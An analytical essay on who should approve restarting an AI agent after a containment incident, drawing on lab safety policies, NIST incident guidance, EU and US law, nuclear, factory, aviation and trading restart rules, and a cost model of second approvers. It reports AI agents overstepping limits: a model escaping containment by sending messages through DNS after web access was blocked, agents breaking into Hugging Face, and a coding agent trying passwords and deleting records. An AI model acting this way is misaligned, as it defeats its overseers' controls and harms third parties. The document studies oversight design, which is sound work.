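The charge is also slightly overstated. Since August, OpenAI has published specific requirements for high-risk research workloads. Model-written code must run inside a virtual machine with two separate layers of network isolation, and the workload may have no direct or indirect internet access. OpenAI also requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. An outsider with enough access could check whether each requirement is met.

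They are still a list of controls and don't measure whether the controls are enough. The newsletter article *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the model that escaped in September found its connections to search engines blocked. It then got messages out through the service that translates domain names into network addresses. A reviewer working down a list could easily have missed that route. A better standard would also require a test result, such as a skilled attacking team failing to get out within a set number of days, and would specify in advance what happens if the team succeeds.

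A company can decide who must consent to a restart without knowing anything about its next model, so technical uncertainty is a poor reason to leave the approver unspecified, though it does justify continuing to revise the test.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and embedded assessors

Other leading developers' policies have similar gaps. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a four-eyes rule under which the chief executive and a designated officer decided together whether a model's required safeguards were in place. The policy also committed Anthropic to rehearsing emergencies, including a pause in training and restrictions on a model already in use, but its list of rehearsals did not include restoring access. Anthropic has since revised the policy. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance body to accept the safety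 case before the general release of a model with dangerous capabilities. This approval came from outside the development team, but it applied to releases rather than restarts.

Either company could extend these procedures to cover a restart after a serious incident, but neither policy barred the people who contained a model from approving the restart.

Zinner asked whether a laboratory that has lost control of a model should decide alone when to try again. In the autumn of 2026, two laboratories gave outside evaluators access, but no say in that decision. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*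 that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The announced terms let the assessors inspect and publish their findings, but do not make a restart depend on their consent, so this is not the outside-body arrangement. The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because an examiner works for a supervisor that can restrict what the bank does, while METR is a nonprofit that can only report what it finds.

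Reporting could still improve a restart. In July, an assessor with an employee's access might have read the messages of both the responders and the team that had noticed the message board in May. But the assessor would have to examine the right period. For the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period began on the day the evaluations resumed, after the repair was finished.

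Giving outside assessors such as METR a veto over restarts would involve someone with no stake in the company's launch dates. But once METR had approved a restart, it would have a stake in that restart going well, which would make its later reports on the agent less independent. A company that wants both an outside approver and an outside critic probably needs two organisations.

### Guidance for companies that run agents

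The closest official guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST, the US standards institute, and two security agencies, NSA and CISA. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies note that it may also apply to companies that deploy them. The seventh of its ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume activity. "Strengthen" implies that the agent should return to a tighter environment than the one it left, not just a repaired one. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that the practices are voluntary, so a company breaks no rule if it lets the people who responded to an incident also approve the agent's restart.

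The agencies' definitions may matter as much as the practice itself, because if staff never classify an event as an incident, there may be no containment and so no restart to approve. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. A "near-miss" is an event that foreseeably could have become one. Under these definitions, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had good reason to record at least a near-miss on 27 June.

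NIST's SP 800-61 Revision 3 (2025) is the standard American guide for ordinary cyberattacks, and the agencies build on it. It recommends checking that restored systems are sound, confirming that they work normally, and declaring recovery complete by set criteria. Senior leaders may hold authority over drastic steps such as shutting down or rebuilding a critical service. The guide does not bar responders from approving the return to service. The Coalition for Secure AI's incident framework, written for AI, does not bar this either.

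Guidance written for servers also fits agents poorly in one respect. After an ordinary break-in, a company can restore a server to its last trusted state because the attacker came from outside. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, not the target, as NIST, NSA and CISA point out. If the dental company reinstalled last month's version of its coding agent, that version would still look for passwords, and an approver who checked only that the software was intact would approve it.

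### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains a strict two-person rule, but it does not cover restarting an AI agent. The rule, in Article 14(5), applies to systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum can be exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

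The EU AI Act's explanatory recitals allow one of the two people required by Article 14(5) to be the system's operator. The article is therefore a four-eyes rule, and a similar rule for restarts would still allow incident responders to take part in the decision.

The Act sets rules for stopping a system and reporting an incident, but it does not name anyone who must approve the restart. A company that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think that it endangers people's health, safety or rights. The system's provider must report a serious incident, normally within 15 days, then investigate it and correct the fault. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Where an authority has itself restricted a system, the company would in practice have to satisfy that authority before restarting it, which is close to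 requiring an outside body's approval.

The EU also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation. Without one, an approver may have only the responders' own diagnosis to rely on.

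California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. State officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. Loss of control of a model counts under SB 53 only if it causes death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Both laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework. Neither law regulates who may approve a restart, so a developer could comply with both and still let its incident responders make that decision alone.

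SB 53 could give legal force to a rule that a company writes for itself. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and California can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI's framework under the law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If OpenAI includes its promised decision rights there, the state could fine it for ignoring them, at least for the catastrophic risks the law covers. If the rights appear only in the internal response plan, outsiders may never learn that someone ignored them.

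### Published rules and actual practice

A published rule shows what a company has promised, but not whether staff follow it under pressure. Most of the public evidence on that comes from people who left OpenAI or disagreed with it. Months before the break-in, two employees warned top executives that the company's security was inadequate, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times. The executives told them that tests had to move as fast as possible so that models could launch on time. An approver inside the company would hear the same argument whenever waiting to restart an agent held up a launch.

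David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, an exclusion rule might achieve little, because the new approver would work in the same culture as the old one.

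But a rule can make a warning harder to ignore. The two employees could only send emails, which the executives could leave unanswered. If one of the two had held a veto, the executives would have had to persuade that person or openly break the rule. Clear rules also protect the staff who use them. Korbak and colleagues recall that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". They were writing about contact with outside organisations, but an approver who must guess the limits of their role has a similar problem.

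The restart of 1 October was an early opportunity to see the safety-case guidelines in use, but published accounts do not include who reviewed the decision or whether anyone wrote a dissent. Even a count of vetoes would be hard to interpret, because a year without one could mean that every safety case was sound or that no reviewer dared to object. Embedded assessors could tell which if their agreed scope let them read the safety cases and dissent reports alongside the final decisions.

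## Restart rules in nuclear power, aviation, trading and machine maintenance

Rules written for AI mostly don't specify who may approve a restart. Several older industries have had to decide this, and their answers conflict. In American factories, the worker who locked a machine off is normally the only person who may unlock it. After two fatal crashes, the American aviation regulator stopped letting Boeing certify its own 737 MAX jets. At nuclear plants, managers can approve a routine restart themselves but must send a puzzling one to a committee. European trading rules contain detailed requirements for stopping an algorithm but few for restarting it.

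### A failed safety system at Salem

On 22 February 1983, the water level in a steam generator at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey fell too low while Unit 1 was starting up. The protection system signalled for an automatic shutdown. Either of two circuit breakers could have shut the reactor down by opening, but both stuck. An operator happened to use the manual switch at almost the same moment, so the reactor shut down anyway and nobody noticed the failure. Staff restarted the unit, and on 25 February the breakers stuck again. The reactor kept running for about 30 seconds until an operator shut it down manually.

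The plant's staff learned of the first failure only on 26 February, after inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, started asking questions and staff went back to a computer printout of the earlier shutdown. Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Status Report*, told the NRC's commissioners that the plant had reviewed each shutdown but had no formal procedure for doing so. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine of the kind at the time, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The NRC's *Issue 75*, a later summary of the case, warned that a reactor that fails to shut down automatically could end in a core melt.

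A different approver would probably have made the same mistake after the first failure. The operators were dealing with a partial loss of electrical power and a large number of alarms, and the handle of the manual switch came off in an operator's hand. The NRC later judged their response prompt and fully satisfactory. If a manager had asked them what happened, they would have described a successful manual shutdown. The evidence of the failure was in the printout, which they were not used to reading.

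The plant's earlier repairs look more like overconfidence. A breaker on Unit 2 failed in August 1982, and one failed there again in January 1983. Staff blamed dirt and corrosion. They cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the tripping mechanism on that breaker and on all the Unit 1 breakers. A representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse, supervised the work. Staff classified the job as unrelated to safety, so nobody from quality assurance reviewed it. Both Unit 1 breakers worked on 20 February and stuck two days later.

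After the second failure, the NRC set conditions for restarting Unit 1, and outside reviewers found faults that the repairers had missed. On 14 March the plant reported that it had successfully completed its short-term tests. Three days later the Franklin Research Center, a laboratory working for the NRC, measured the force needed to trip six of the breakers. One installed on Unit 1 needed 38 ounces, although Westinghouse rejects any breaker that needs more than 31. The plant's test plan was also too lenient, because a replacement part that failed a trial could still pass by succeeding in enough further ones. NRC staff had accepted this plan until a consultant objected.

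This is good evidence that people outside a repair team can catch its errors. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary second signature would catch them, because these reviewers had a laboratory, several weeks and the power to keep the reactor off. The NRC's own staff were also outsiders, but they let the lenient test through, and the consultant who caught it had examined the breakers closely.

### The review before a reactor restarts

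In July 1983, the NRC sent Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, to every American nuclear plant. The letter called for programmes to make sure that the causes of an unplanned shutdown are "fully understood prior to plant restart". ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", the industry's term for a failure to shut down automatically.

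Each plant had to describe its own procedure. NRC staff then took the best features of the replies and turned them into guidelines, which they applied to Salem in the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*. A plant should meet four criteria before anyone authorises a restart:

- The review team has determined the root cause and the sequence of events.
- Staff have taken near-term action to correct the cause.
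- The team's analysis has confirmed that the major safety systems responded within their specified limits.
- The review has not uncovered a new safety concern, such as a cause that recurs much more often than expected.

If the plant fails any of these, its operations review committee, or a group with similar authority and experience, makes an independent assessment.

Two people lead the review. One is a manager, at shift-supervisor level or above, who holds or has held a senior operator's licence for the plant. The other is a shift technical advisor, or an engineer trained to analyse how a reactor behaves during sudden changes. Both must agree before they recommend a restart. If either refuses, the reactor stays off until the committee has reviewed the shutdown. The plant must also preserve the physical evidence that an independent assessor would need.

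The guidelines do not bar a supervisor who was on duty during the shutdown from leading the review. At Salem, the senior shift supervisor writes the report and the operations manager grants or refuses the restart. This resembles an added signature, except that the second signer works in the same department. If the cause is unclear or equipment may have malfunctioned, the committee first reviews the event, and then the plant's general manager decides on the restart.

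NRC staff asked why the general manager did not make every restart decision, since he was responsible for the whole facility. They accepted the plant's answer that he or his assistant would hear about every event and could redirect the operations manager. They pressed harder on whether operations staff could interpret the computer printouts, which they doubted, and the plant agreed that an instrument supervisor who understood the printouts would read each one before a restart. That requirement directly addresses the mistake of 22 February, whereas another signature from an equally uninformed manager would not have.

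Whether a restart goes to the committee depends partly on whether the reviewers believe they know the cause. Salem's staff wrongly thought in January that they had found the cause, and OpenAI's responders made the same mistake in July 2026. A rule that sends only unexplained failures to a committee will miss failures that staff have explained incorrectly.

The last two criteria partly make up for this, because a confident diagnosis does not satisfy them. A reviewer who read the printout would have seen that the shutdown system had failed, whatever the operators believed about the cause. The reviewer would also have seen from the maintenance history that this was the third such failure in about six months. An approver at a company that runs AI agents could similarly ask whether the alarm and the off-switch worked, and whether the agent had done anything like this before. At the dental company,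 an approver who asked the second question would have found the other passwords that the agent had tried during the previous month.

### The worker who applied the lock removes it

Machine repair in American factories follows nearly the opposite rule, because the worker who locks a machine off must also be the one to remove the lock. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, has enforced this rule since 1990 under *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*. Before cleaning or mending a machine, a worker shuts it down, disconnects its power and fixes a lock to the switch or valve. The lock identifies its owner. The worker then checks that the machine has no power, does the job, inspects the area and makes sure everyone is clear before removing the lock.

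When a crew services a machine, each member puts a personal lock on a shared device. The machine cannot start until the last member has finished.

The one exception applies when the worker who owns the lock is unavailable. The employer may then direct someone else to remove it, but only under a written procedure that it has trained people to use. The employer must verify that the worker is not on the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know the lock has been removed before they start work there again. An OSHA letter reposted by J. J. Keller describes "one person, one lock, one key" as the preferred practice and allows a master key only under this exception.

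The rule protects the worker inside the machine, who knows better than anyone else whether it is safe to start and has every reason to be careful. *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008) describes a man who was cleaning an industrial mixer when a supervisor started it from a remote control panel. The supervisor assumed that a safety switch was open and could not see into the mixer. He had the authority to restart it and a fresh perspective, but did not know that the man was inside.

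The worker's control over the lock is the strongest counter-example to an exclusion rule, under which the worker could only have warned the supervisor, who could have ignored the warning. But by removing the lock, the worker confirms only that nobody is in danger from the repair. A manager may still decide to leave the machine off, perhaps because the repair was poor. Removing the lock is therefore like giving one of the two consents in an added signature.

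Workers control their own locks, but the same OSHA regulation separates duties for inspections. At least once a year, an employer must have someone inspect how workers use each lockout procedure, and the inspector cannot be one of the people who use it.

Most of the reasoning behind the lock does not apply to AI agents. The engineer who cancels an agent's password is in no physical danger if it restarts, and if it returns too early, the clinics and their patients suffer more than she does. She also can't confirm that a restart is safe by looking, as a mechanic can when he checks that his arms are out of the mixer. Nobody can see, for example, whether an agent has stopped treating dormant accounts as test data.

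OSHA's rule does carry over to unfinished work. Responders may spend days repairing the same records that the agent uses, and an early restart could overwrite their work. A company could let each responder place a personal hold on the agent and lift it when they finish. Lifting a hold would mean only that the work is done, and the approver would still judge whether the agent is safe. The company would also need an exception, like OSHA's, for responders who are on holiday or have left the firm.

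### What a rule's survival proves

The best statistical test of the lockout rule was much less encouraging than the rule's survival for more than three decades might suggest. OSHA reviewed the rule in the late 1990s and kept it unchanged, relying on comments and testimony from industry.

In *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy*, Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2007) compared deaths from machinery in manufacturing before and after the agency's rule took effect in 1990. The death rate barely changed during the 1980s, then fell by 4.59% a year from 1990 to 2001. But machinery deaths in construction, which the rule does not cover, fell by 4.53% a year over the same period. After allowing for changes in the economy and the workforce, the researchers found no significant effect. Their central estimate was a tiny increase of 0.05 deaths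 per 100,000 full-time workers.

The rule may still save lives. The researchers had to count all machinery deaths, because official records do not identify those that a lock could have prevented. They estimated a 50% to 80% chance of detecting the benefit that OSHA had predicted, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They suggest that some employers already used locks before 1990, while others ignored the rule afterwards. They also tested the regulation as a whole, so their result does not show the separate effect of requiring workers to remove their own locks.

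The later study of individual deaths, which covers 592 fatal incidents from 1984 to 1997, supports the explanation that many employers ignored the rule. In at least 58.8% of the incidents, nobody had tried to lock the machine, and the share was almost as high after 1990 as before. Workers had used the energy control procedures in only seven incidents. This is limited evidence that locks work, because the researchers did not know how often workers used them without incident and could not tell what had gone wrong in about a quarter of the cases.

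A regulation can therefore last for decades even though many workplaces ignore it and nobody has shown that it helps. A regulator also risks blame for the next death if it repeals a safety rule, but seldom if it keeps the rule. A rule's survival is slightly stronger evidence of its value when the regulator has reviewed its rules and removed some of them. The NRC did this in *Supplement 1 to Generic Letter 83-28* (1992), which dropped the requirements to life-test the breakers and replace them periodically. But this doesn't establish whether the review before restart has prevented any accidents.

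Companies that run AI agents have one advantage over factories, where a worker can reach into a mixer without first locking off its power. They can build their access systems to keep an agent's permissions off until the required people have consented, and can then at least find out whether staff followed the rule.

### Boeing's airworthiness certificates

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some companies do certification work on its behalf. Boeing does this work through a unit that represents the FAA and is independent of the rest of the company. The unit's tasks include issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that individual aircraft are safe to operate. The FAA took this task back for the 737 MAX in 2019, during the jets' return to service after the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems.

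For these aircraft, the FAA had replaced an approver inside Boeing with one outside it. Boeing's unit was already separate from the people who built the jets, but the FAA evidently no longer considered that enough. A company that plans to satisfy an exclusion rule with an internal risk team may face the same objection. However, the certificates cover individual aircraft at the end of production, and restoring an agent is more like deciding that a whole grounded fleet may fly again.

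Outside approval also took up time that inspectors could have spent finding faults during assembly. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to observe critical stages of assembly and look for trends in production.

Alternating the weeks also allowed a rare comparison between two approvers of the same product. The FAA (2026) reported that production quality findings over eight months were comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026, the FAA returned the task to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, while continuing its own inspections and audits.

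The comparison is better evidence than the fact that a rule has survived, but it has large gaps. The FAA published no figures, and Boeing had every reason to be careful while the agency was comparing the two sets of weeks. Similar findings could also mean that the aircraft built in those months had few defects for either approver to find. The trial also began after the FAA had issued the 737 MAX certificates itself for six years, so it does not show that Boeing could have been trusted to issue them in 2019.

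A company could use the same method on its own approvers. Responders and an outside approver could each judge a proposed restoration before learning the other's decision, and the company could later check who was right. Most companies will have too few incidents to learn much this way, though drills with planted faults would give them more cases. If the responders judged as well as the outsider over a long period, the company could return some approvals to them in stages, as it does with an agent's autonomy.

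### Switching a trading algorithm back on

A faulty trading algorithm resembles a faulty AI agent more closely than a reactor or an aircraft does, because it is software that acts faster than people can follow and can do a lot of damage in minutes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they are connected to. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets authority, calls this essential, particularly when an algorithm is not behaving as expected.

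The article on the kill function in the European Commission's regulation does not specify who may resume trading after someone has used it. A narrower rule in another article requires firms to limit how many times a strategy can execute automatically. A system that reaches the limit stays disabled until a designated member of staff re-enables it. The firm chooses that person, who may work on the trading desk. The rule therefore makes an identifiable person responsible for the restart but does not require a fresh judgement.

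The rules require more scrutiny to release a single order that a firm's automatic checks have blocked than to re-enable a whole strategy that has reached its limit. To release the order, the firm's risk managers must verify the case and a designated individual must authorise it. The firm may do this only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances.

Firms must also separate their trading desks from risk control and compliance. The stated purpose is to prevent anyone from concealing unauthorised trading, which was also the bookkeepers' concern. While an algorithm is running, both the trader in charge and a risk controller who does not report to that trader must monitor it. The firm therefore has a second person who knows the system and has seen it go wrong. That person would be a much better approver than a manager who first hears of the system after the incident, but few companies that run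 AI agents have one.

Repairing an algorithm before restarting it can add another approver, because someone designated by senior management must authorise any substantial update before the firm deploys it. This requirement does not apply if the firm restarts the algorithm unchanged. That makes sense if the main danger is new code, but an AI agent that has just deleted patient records may be more dangerous unchanged than repaired. A company that relies on its ordinary approval process for software changes to control restarts would have the same gap.

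### Why the answers differ

Part of the difference comes from who gets hurt. The lockout rule gives control to the person whose body is at risk. Airline passengers cannot inspect a jet before it leaves the factory, so a regulator acts for them. The people responding to an agent incident are usually in Boeing's position, since most of the harm from a bad restart falls on customers or strangers, as it fell on Hugging Face in July 2026. Applying the lockout principle to agents would let someone who represents those people block a restart. At the dental company, that might be the head of customer support, who would have to answer the clinics' calls if the agent deleted more records. She may know nothing about databases, so her consent could only supplement a technical review.

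A nuclear plant can use a lighter restart procedure when the review has established the cause and the safety systems worked as designed. This saves effort on routine shutdowns and reserves the committee for difficult ones. The weakness is that the people closest to the event help decide whether it was routine. A company could correct this by having an outsider judge only whether the evidence establishes the cause. If it does, the responders and their manager could approve the restart. The outsider would have much less to read than for a full approval, and would be checking the judgment on which responders are most likely to be overconfident.

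The consequences of waiting differ just as much. A reactor that is off earns nothing but is relatively safe, so there is time for a review, though the NRC estimated that the requirements it introduced after Salem would take the industry 50,233 hours of paperwork a year. In trading, waiting can be dangerous. The kill function cancels orders that have not yet gone through, but the firm still owns whatever its algorithm has already bought, and the price may be falling. Someone may need to trade within minutes to limit the loss, which is a good reason not to make every restart wait for a committee.

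Most contained agents, including the dental company's, are more like the reactor. The exception is an agent stopped partway through a job, such as moving patient records from one database to another, where some clinics have to work from incomplete files until the job is finished or reversed. Responders need authority to do either immediately, by hand or by running the agent with access to that job alone while a person approves each step. Someone else can then make the wider decision about the agent's autonomy later.

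## Theory: what a second approver adds and what it costs

A second approver may catch a bad repair that the first one missed. But both may miss it, and the agent stays off during the extra review. A small model can express these effects in dollars. Its numbers are all illustrative, so the totals matter less than how they change when one input does.

### One approver and two

Suppose a company's responders have repaired an agent and want to restore its full autonomy. The repair is inadequate with probability q = 0.2. A single approver reviews the repair and misses an inadequate one with probability m = 0.3. A wrongful restart, meaning one with an inadequate repair, costs $10 million. The expected loss, the average over many such decisions, is 0.2 × 0.3 × $10 million, or $600,000.

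If two approvers must both agree, a wrongful restart happens only when both miss the fault. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability m², or 0.09, and the expected loss falls to $180,000. But two colleagues have often read the same summary and made the same assumptions. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the approvers always miss the same faults. Both miss with probability m² + r·m(1 − m). At r = 0.5 this is 0.195, and the expected loss is $390,000.

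The saving from the second approver is q × m(1 − m) × (1 − r) × $10 million. It falls steadily as r, the correlation between the two approvers' mistakes, rises, and it reaches zero when they always make the same mistakes.

Engineers who estimate human error at nuclear plants use the same formula. Their handbook for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) defines five levels of dependence between actions, and "high" dependence corresponds to r = 0.5. At that level, the second approver in the restart model misses 65% of the faults the first one missed, instead of 30%. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook documented no basis for its levels and advised readers to revise them. Engineers have still used them unchanged for over four decades, so there is precedent for using 0.5 but little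 evidence for it.

Choosing an approver from another team does not guarantee a low correlation between errors. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), which covers a related nuclear method, traces linked errors to a mistaken picture of the situation that persists from one action to the next. Different crews can share such a picture. Correcting it takes new information that people don't explain away, and an approver who reads only the responders' summary gets no new information.

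*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of backup systems in engineering, describes this problem in the first Ariane 5 rocket. The rocket's guidance computer shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. An identical backup took over, reached the same result and shut down milliseconds later. Downer contrasts this with US Navy navigators, who check a satellite position against landmarks. An approver could similarly work from the raw logs before reading the responders' account, though the logs and the account may both omit the same event.

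### When sharing the task makes each check worse

We have assumed so far that each approver checks as carefully as they would alone. Sagan (2004) warned against that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts were urging the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan argued that more guards could make a site less secure. One of his reasons was diffusion of responsibility, which he called "social shirking".

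Suppose that sharing the decision raises each approver's miss rate from 30% to 45%. At r = 0.5 the expected loss is then $652,500, which is worse than with one approver. The 15-point drop in effectiveness is the amount Sagan assumed for each added guard, according to Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In this reply to Sagan, Bunn objected that nobody had public data on how strong shirking was, and that the answer depended on it. He tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead of subtracting 15 points. The same alternatives give very different results for approvers:

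| Effect of sharing on each approver | Miss rate | Loss if errors are unrelated | Loss at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $180,000 | $390,000 |
| Effectiveness × 0.95 | 33.5% | $224,000 | $447,000 |
| Effectiveness × 0.85 | 40.5% | $328,000 | $569,000 |
| Effectiveness − 15 points | 45% | $405,000 | $652,500 |

Only the last figure exceeds the $600,000 loss with a single approver. Shirking of this size wastes much of the second approver's effort, but it does net harm only when the two approvers also tend to make the same mistakes. Ghaffarzadegan reached a similar result in *How a System Backfires* by simulating Sagan's guards. Shirking alone made the guard force inefficient. Security fell because of the risk of recruiting infiltrators, and shirking then made the fall worse. This result depends partly on his assumption that no guard's effectiveness would drop below 55%.

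Sagan also warned of "overcompensation", in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Downer gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA knew the seals in its joints were troublesome but trusted them because each had a backup. A company might likewise restore wider access to an agent because two people had approved it. In the model at r = 0.5, the second approver's benefit disappears if wider access raises the cost of a wrongful restart from $10 million to about $15.4 million. It also disappears if the share of inadequate repairs rises from 20% to about 31% because responders expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

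An added safeguard can also fail in a way that causes the whole system to fail. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, with engines that each have a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight. One in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines raise the chance of an explosion by more than they lower the chance of losing all power. An approver who can only accept or reject a repair adds little risk of this kind, but one who can alter it after the responders have tested it adds more. It is therefore safer for approvers to send a repair back than to change it themselves.

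### Delay and the refusal of sound repairs

If the second review takes two days and the agent's absence costs $50,000 a day, the review adds $100,000 to the cost of every decision. With no shirking, the total cost at r = 0.5 is then $490,000. The second approver still saves $110,000, down from $210,000 without the delay.

Approvers also refuse some sound repairs. Suppose each approver refuses 10% of them, and a wrongful refusal keeps the agent off for another five days, at a cost of $250,000. With one approver, the expected cost of these refusals is 0.8 × 0.1 × $250,000, or $20,000. With two, either can block the restart. If their wrongful refusals also have a correlation of 0.5, at least one of them refuses 14.5% of sound repairs, which raises the expected cost to $29,000. The total expected cost is $620,000 with one approver and $519,000 with two.

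That comparison reverses if a wrongful refusal lasts longer than about 61 days. Keeping the agent off for 90 days costs $4.5 million, and the totals become $960,000 with one approver and $1,012,000 with two. The company is then worse off with two approvers, even though they catch more bad repairs. A company that wants a second approver should therefore also set a date for reconsidering any refusal.

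*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) proves the general version of this trade-off. It compares organisations where two people must both accept a project with those where either can accept it alone. Requiring both lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

They also gave a test for whether the second review is worth having, based on what the organisation should do when the reviewers disagree. If it should accept the project anyway, requiring both approvals does harm. If two approvers whose errors are unrelated review 1,000 repairs, they will disagree about 84 inadequate repairs and 144 sound ones. Restarting the agent in all these cases would cost $840 million, while refusing to restart it would cost $36 million at five days each. The company should therefore refuse when the approvers disagree, so the second review has value.

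A company ends up with their other arrangement, in which one yes is enough, if a team refused by one approver can take its request to another. If the two approvers' errors are unrelated, at least one of them will miss the problem in 51% of bad repairs, and the expected loss rises to $1.02 million. A refusal has to bind every other approver until the repair or the evidence changes.

Sah and Stiglitz also analysed committees. If any two of three independent approvers can grant a restart, they let through 21.6% of bad repairs and refuse 2.8% of sound ones, compared with 30% and 10% for a single approver. Such a committee could suit a company that loses most from lasting refusals, but if two of its members are responders, they can outvote the outsider. Three colleagues will also seldom be fully independent.

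Their basic model leaves out the time a review takes, and its approvers tell each other only whether they would accept. The model fits a form with two signature boxes better than a meeting where people explain their reasons, so it can't be used to determine how much responders should contribute to an approver's decision.

### Adding an approver or excluding one

Responders' bias towards an early restart seems a good reason to take away their signature, but an added signature already guards against it. Whenever both approvers miss a bad repair, the outsider has missed it. Both therefore cannot miss more often than the outsider does, and by the same argument they cannot miss more often than the responder does. In symbols:

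P(both miss) ≤ the smaller of P(responder misses) and P(outsider misses)

This holds for any correlation and any amount of bias. Even if the responder would approve every repair, the outsider still stops 70% of the bad ones, the same as under an exclusion rule. If the responder would reject any bad repairs that the outsider would approve, requiring both signatures stops more. Bias towards restarting therefore does not by itself justify excluding responders.

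The earlier loss of $652,500 is consistent with this proof. Each approver in the pair missed 45% of bad repairs, but only about 33% got past both. The loss arose because each would have missed only 30% when working alone. The proof assumes that approvers' behaviour stays the same, so a case for excluding responders has to rest on how they change the outsider's behaviour or on how often they refuse.

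Responders may sway the outsider. Excluding them is then better than adding the outsider's signature to theirs if the share of their mistakes that the outsider accepts is larger than the outsider's miss rate when working alone divided by the responders' miss rate. Suppose responders miss 60% of bad repairs and the outsider alone misses 30%. Exclusion is better if the outsider accepts more than half of the bad repairs that responders endorse. If the outsider accepts 65%, an added signature leads to a loss of $780,000, compared with $600,000 under exclusion. If responders miss 90%, exclusion is better once the outsider accepts more than a third of their mistakes. Bias therefore matters, because the more biased the responders are, the less they have to sway the outsider before an added signature does worse than exclusion.

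Even when a rule bars responders from approving the restoration, they still give evidence, and a confident engineer can persuade the outside approver. A company worried about this could have the outsider write down a provisional decision before learning what the responders think, whether or not responders can also approve.

An outside approver might also check less because responders share the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why this can be rational. In their model, a superior has the right to decide on a subordinate's proposal and chooses how hard to investigate it. She investigates until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − αe)B, where B is what her best option is worth to her, e is the probability that the subordinate knows the options, and α is the fraction of B she can expect if she accepts his favourite. With e at 0.9,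 raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the value of finding out for herself from 55% of B to 19%. An outsider who trusts diligent responders likewise has less reason to open the logs.

Aghion and Tirole also find that when several superiors share the benefit of a decision, each may leave the checking to the others. Superiors with conflicting interests may have more reason to inform themselves and to use a veto. This favours pairing a responder with someone who would suffer from a bad restart, such as the head of customer support, over pairing two engineers from one department. Excluding the responder from the decision would make the outsider solely responsible, but the outsider would still be tempted to trust whoever did the repair. Experiments have measured how much less people check when they share a task.

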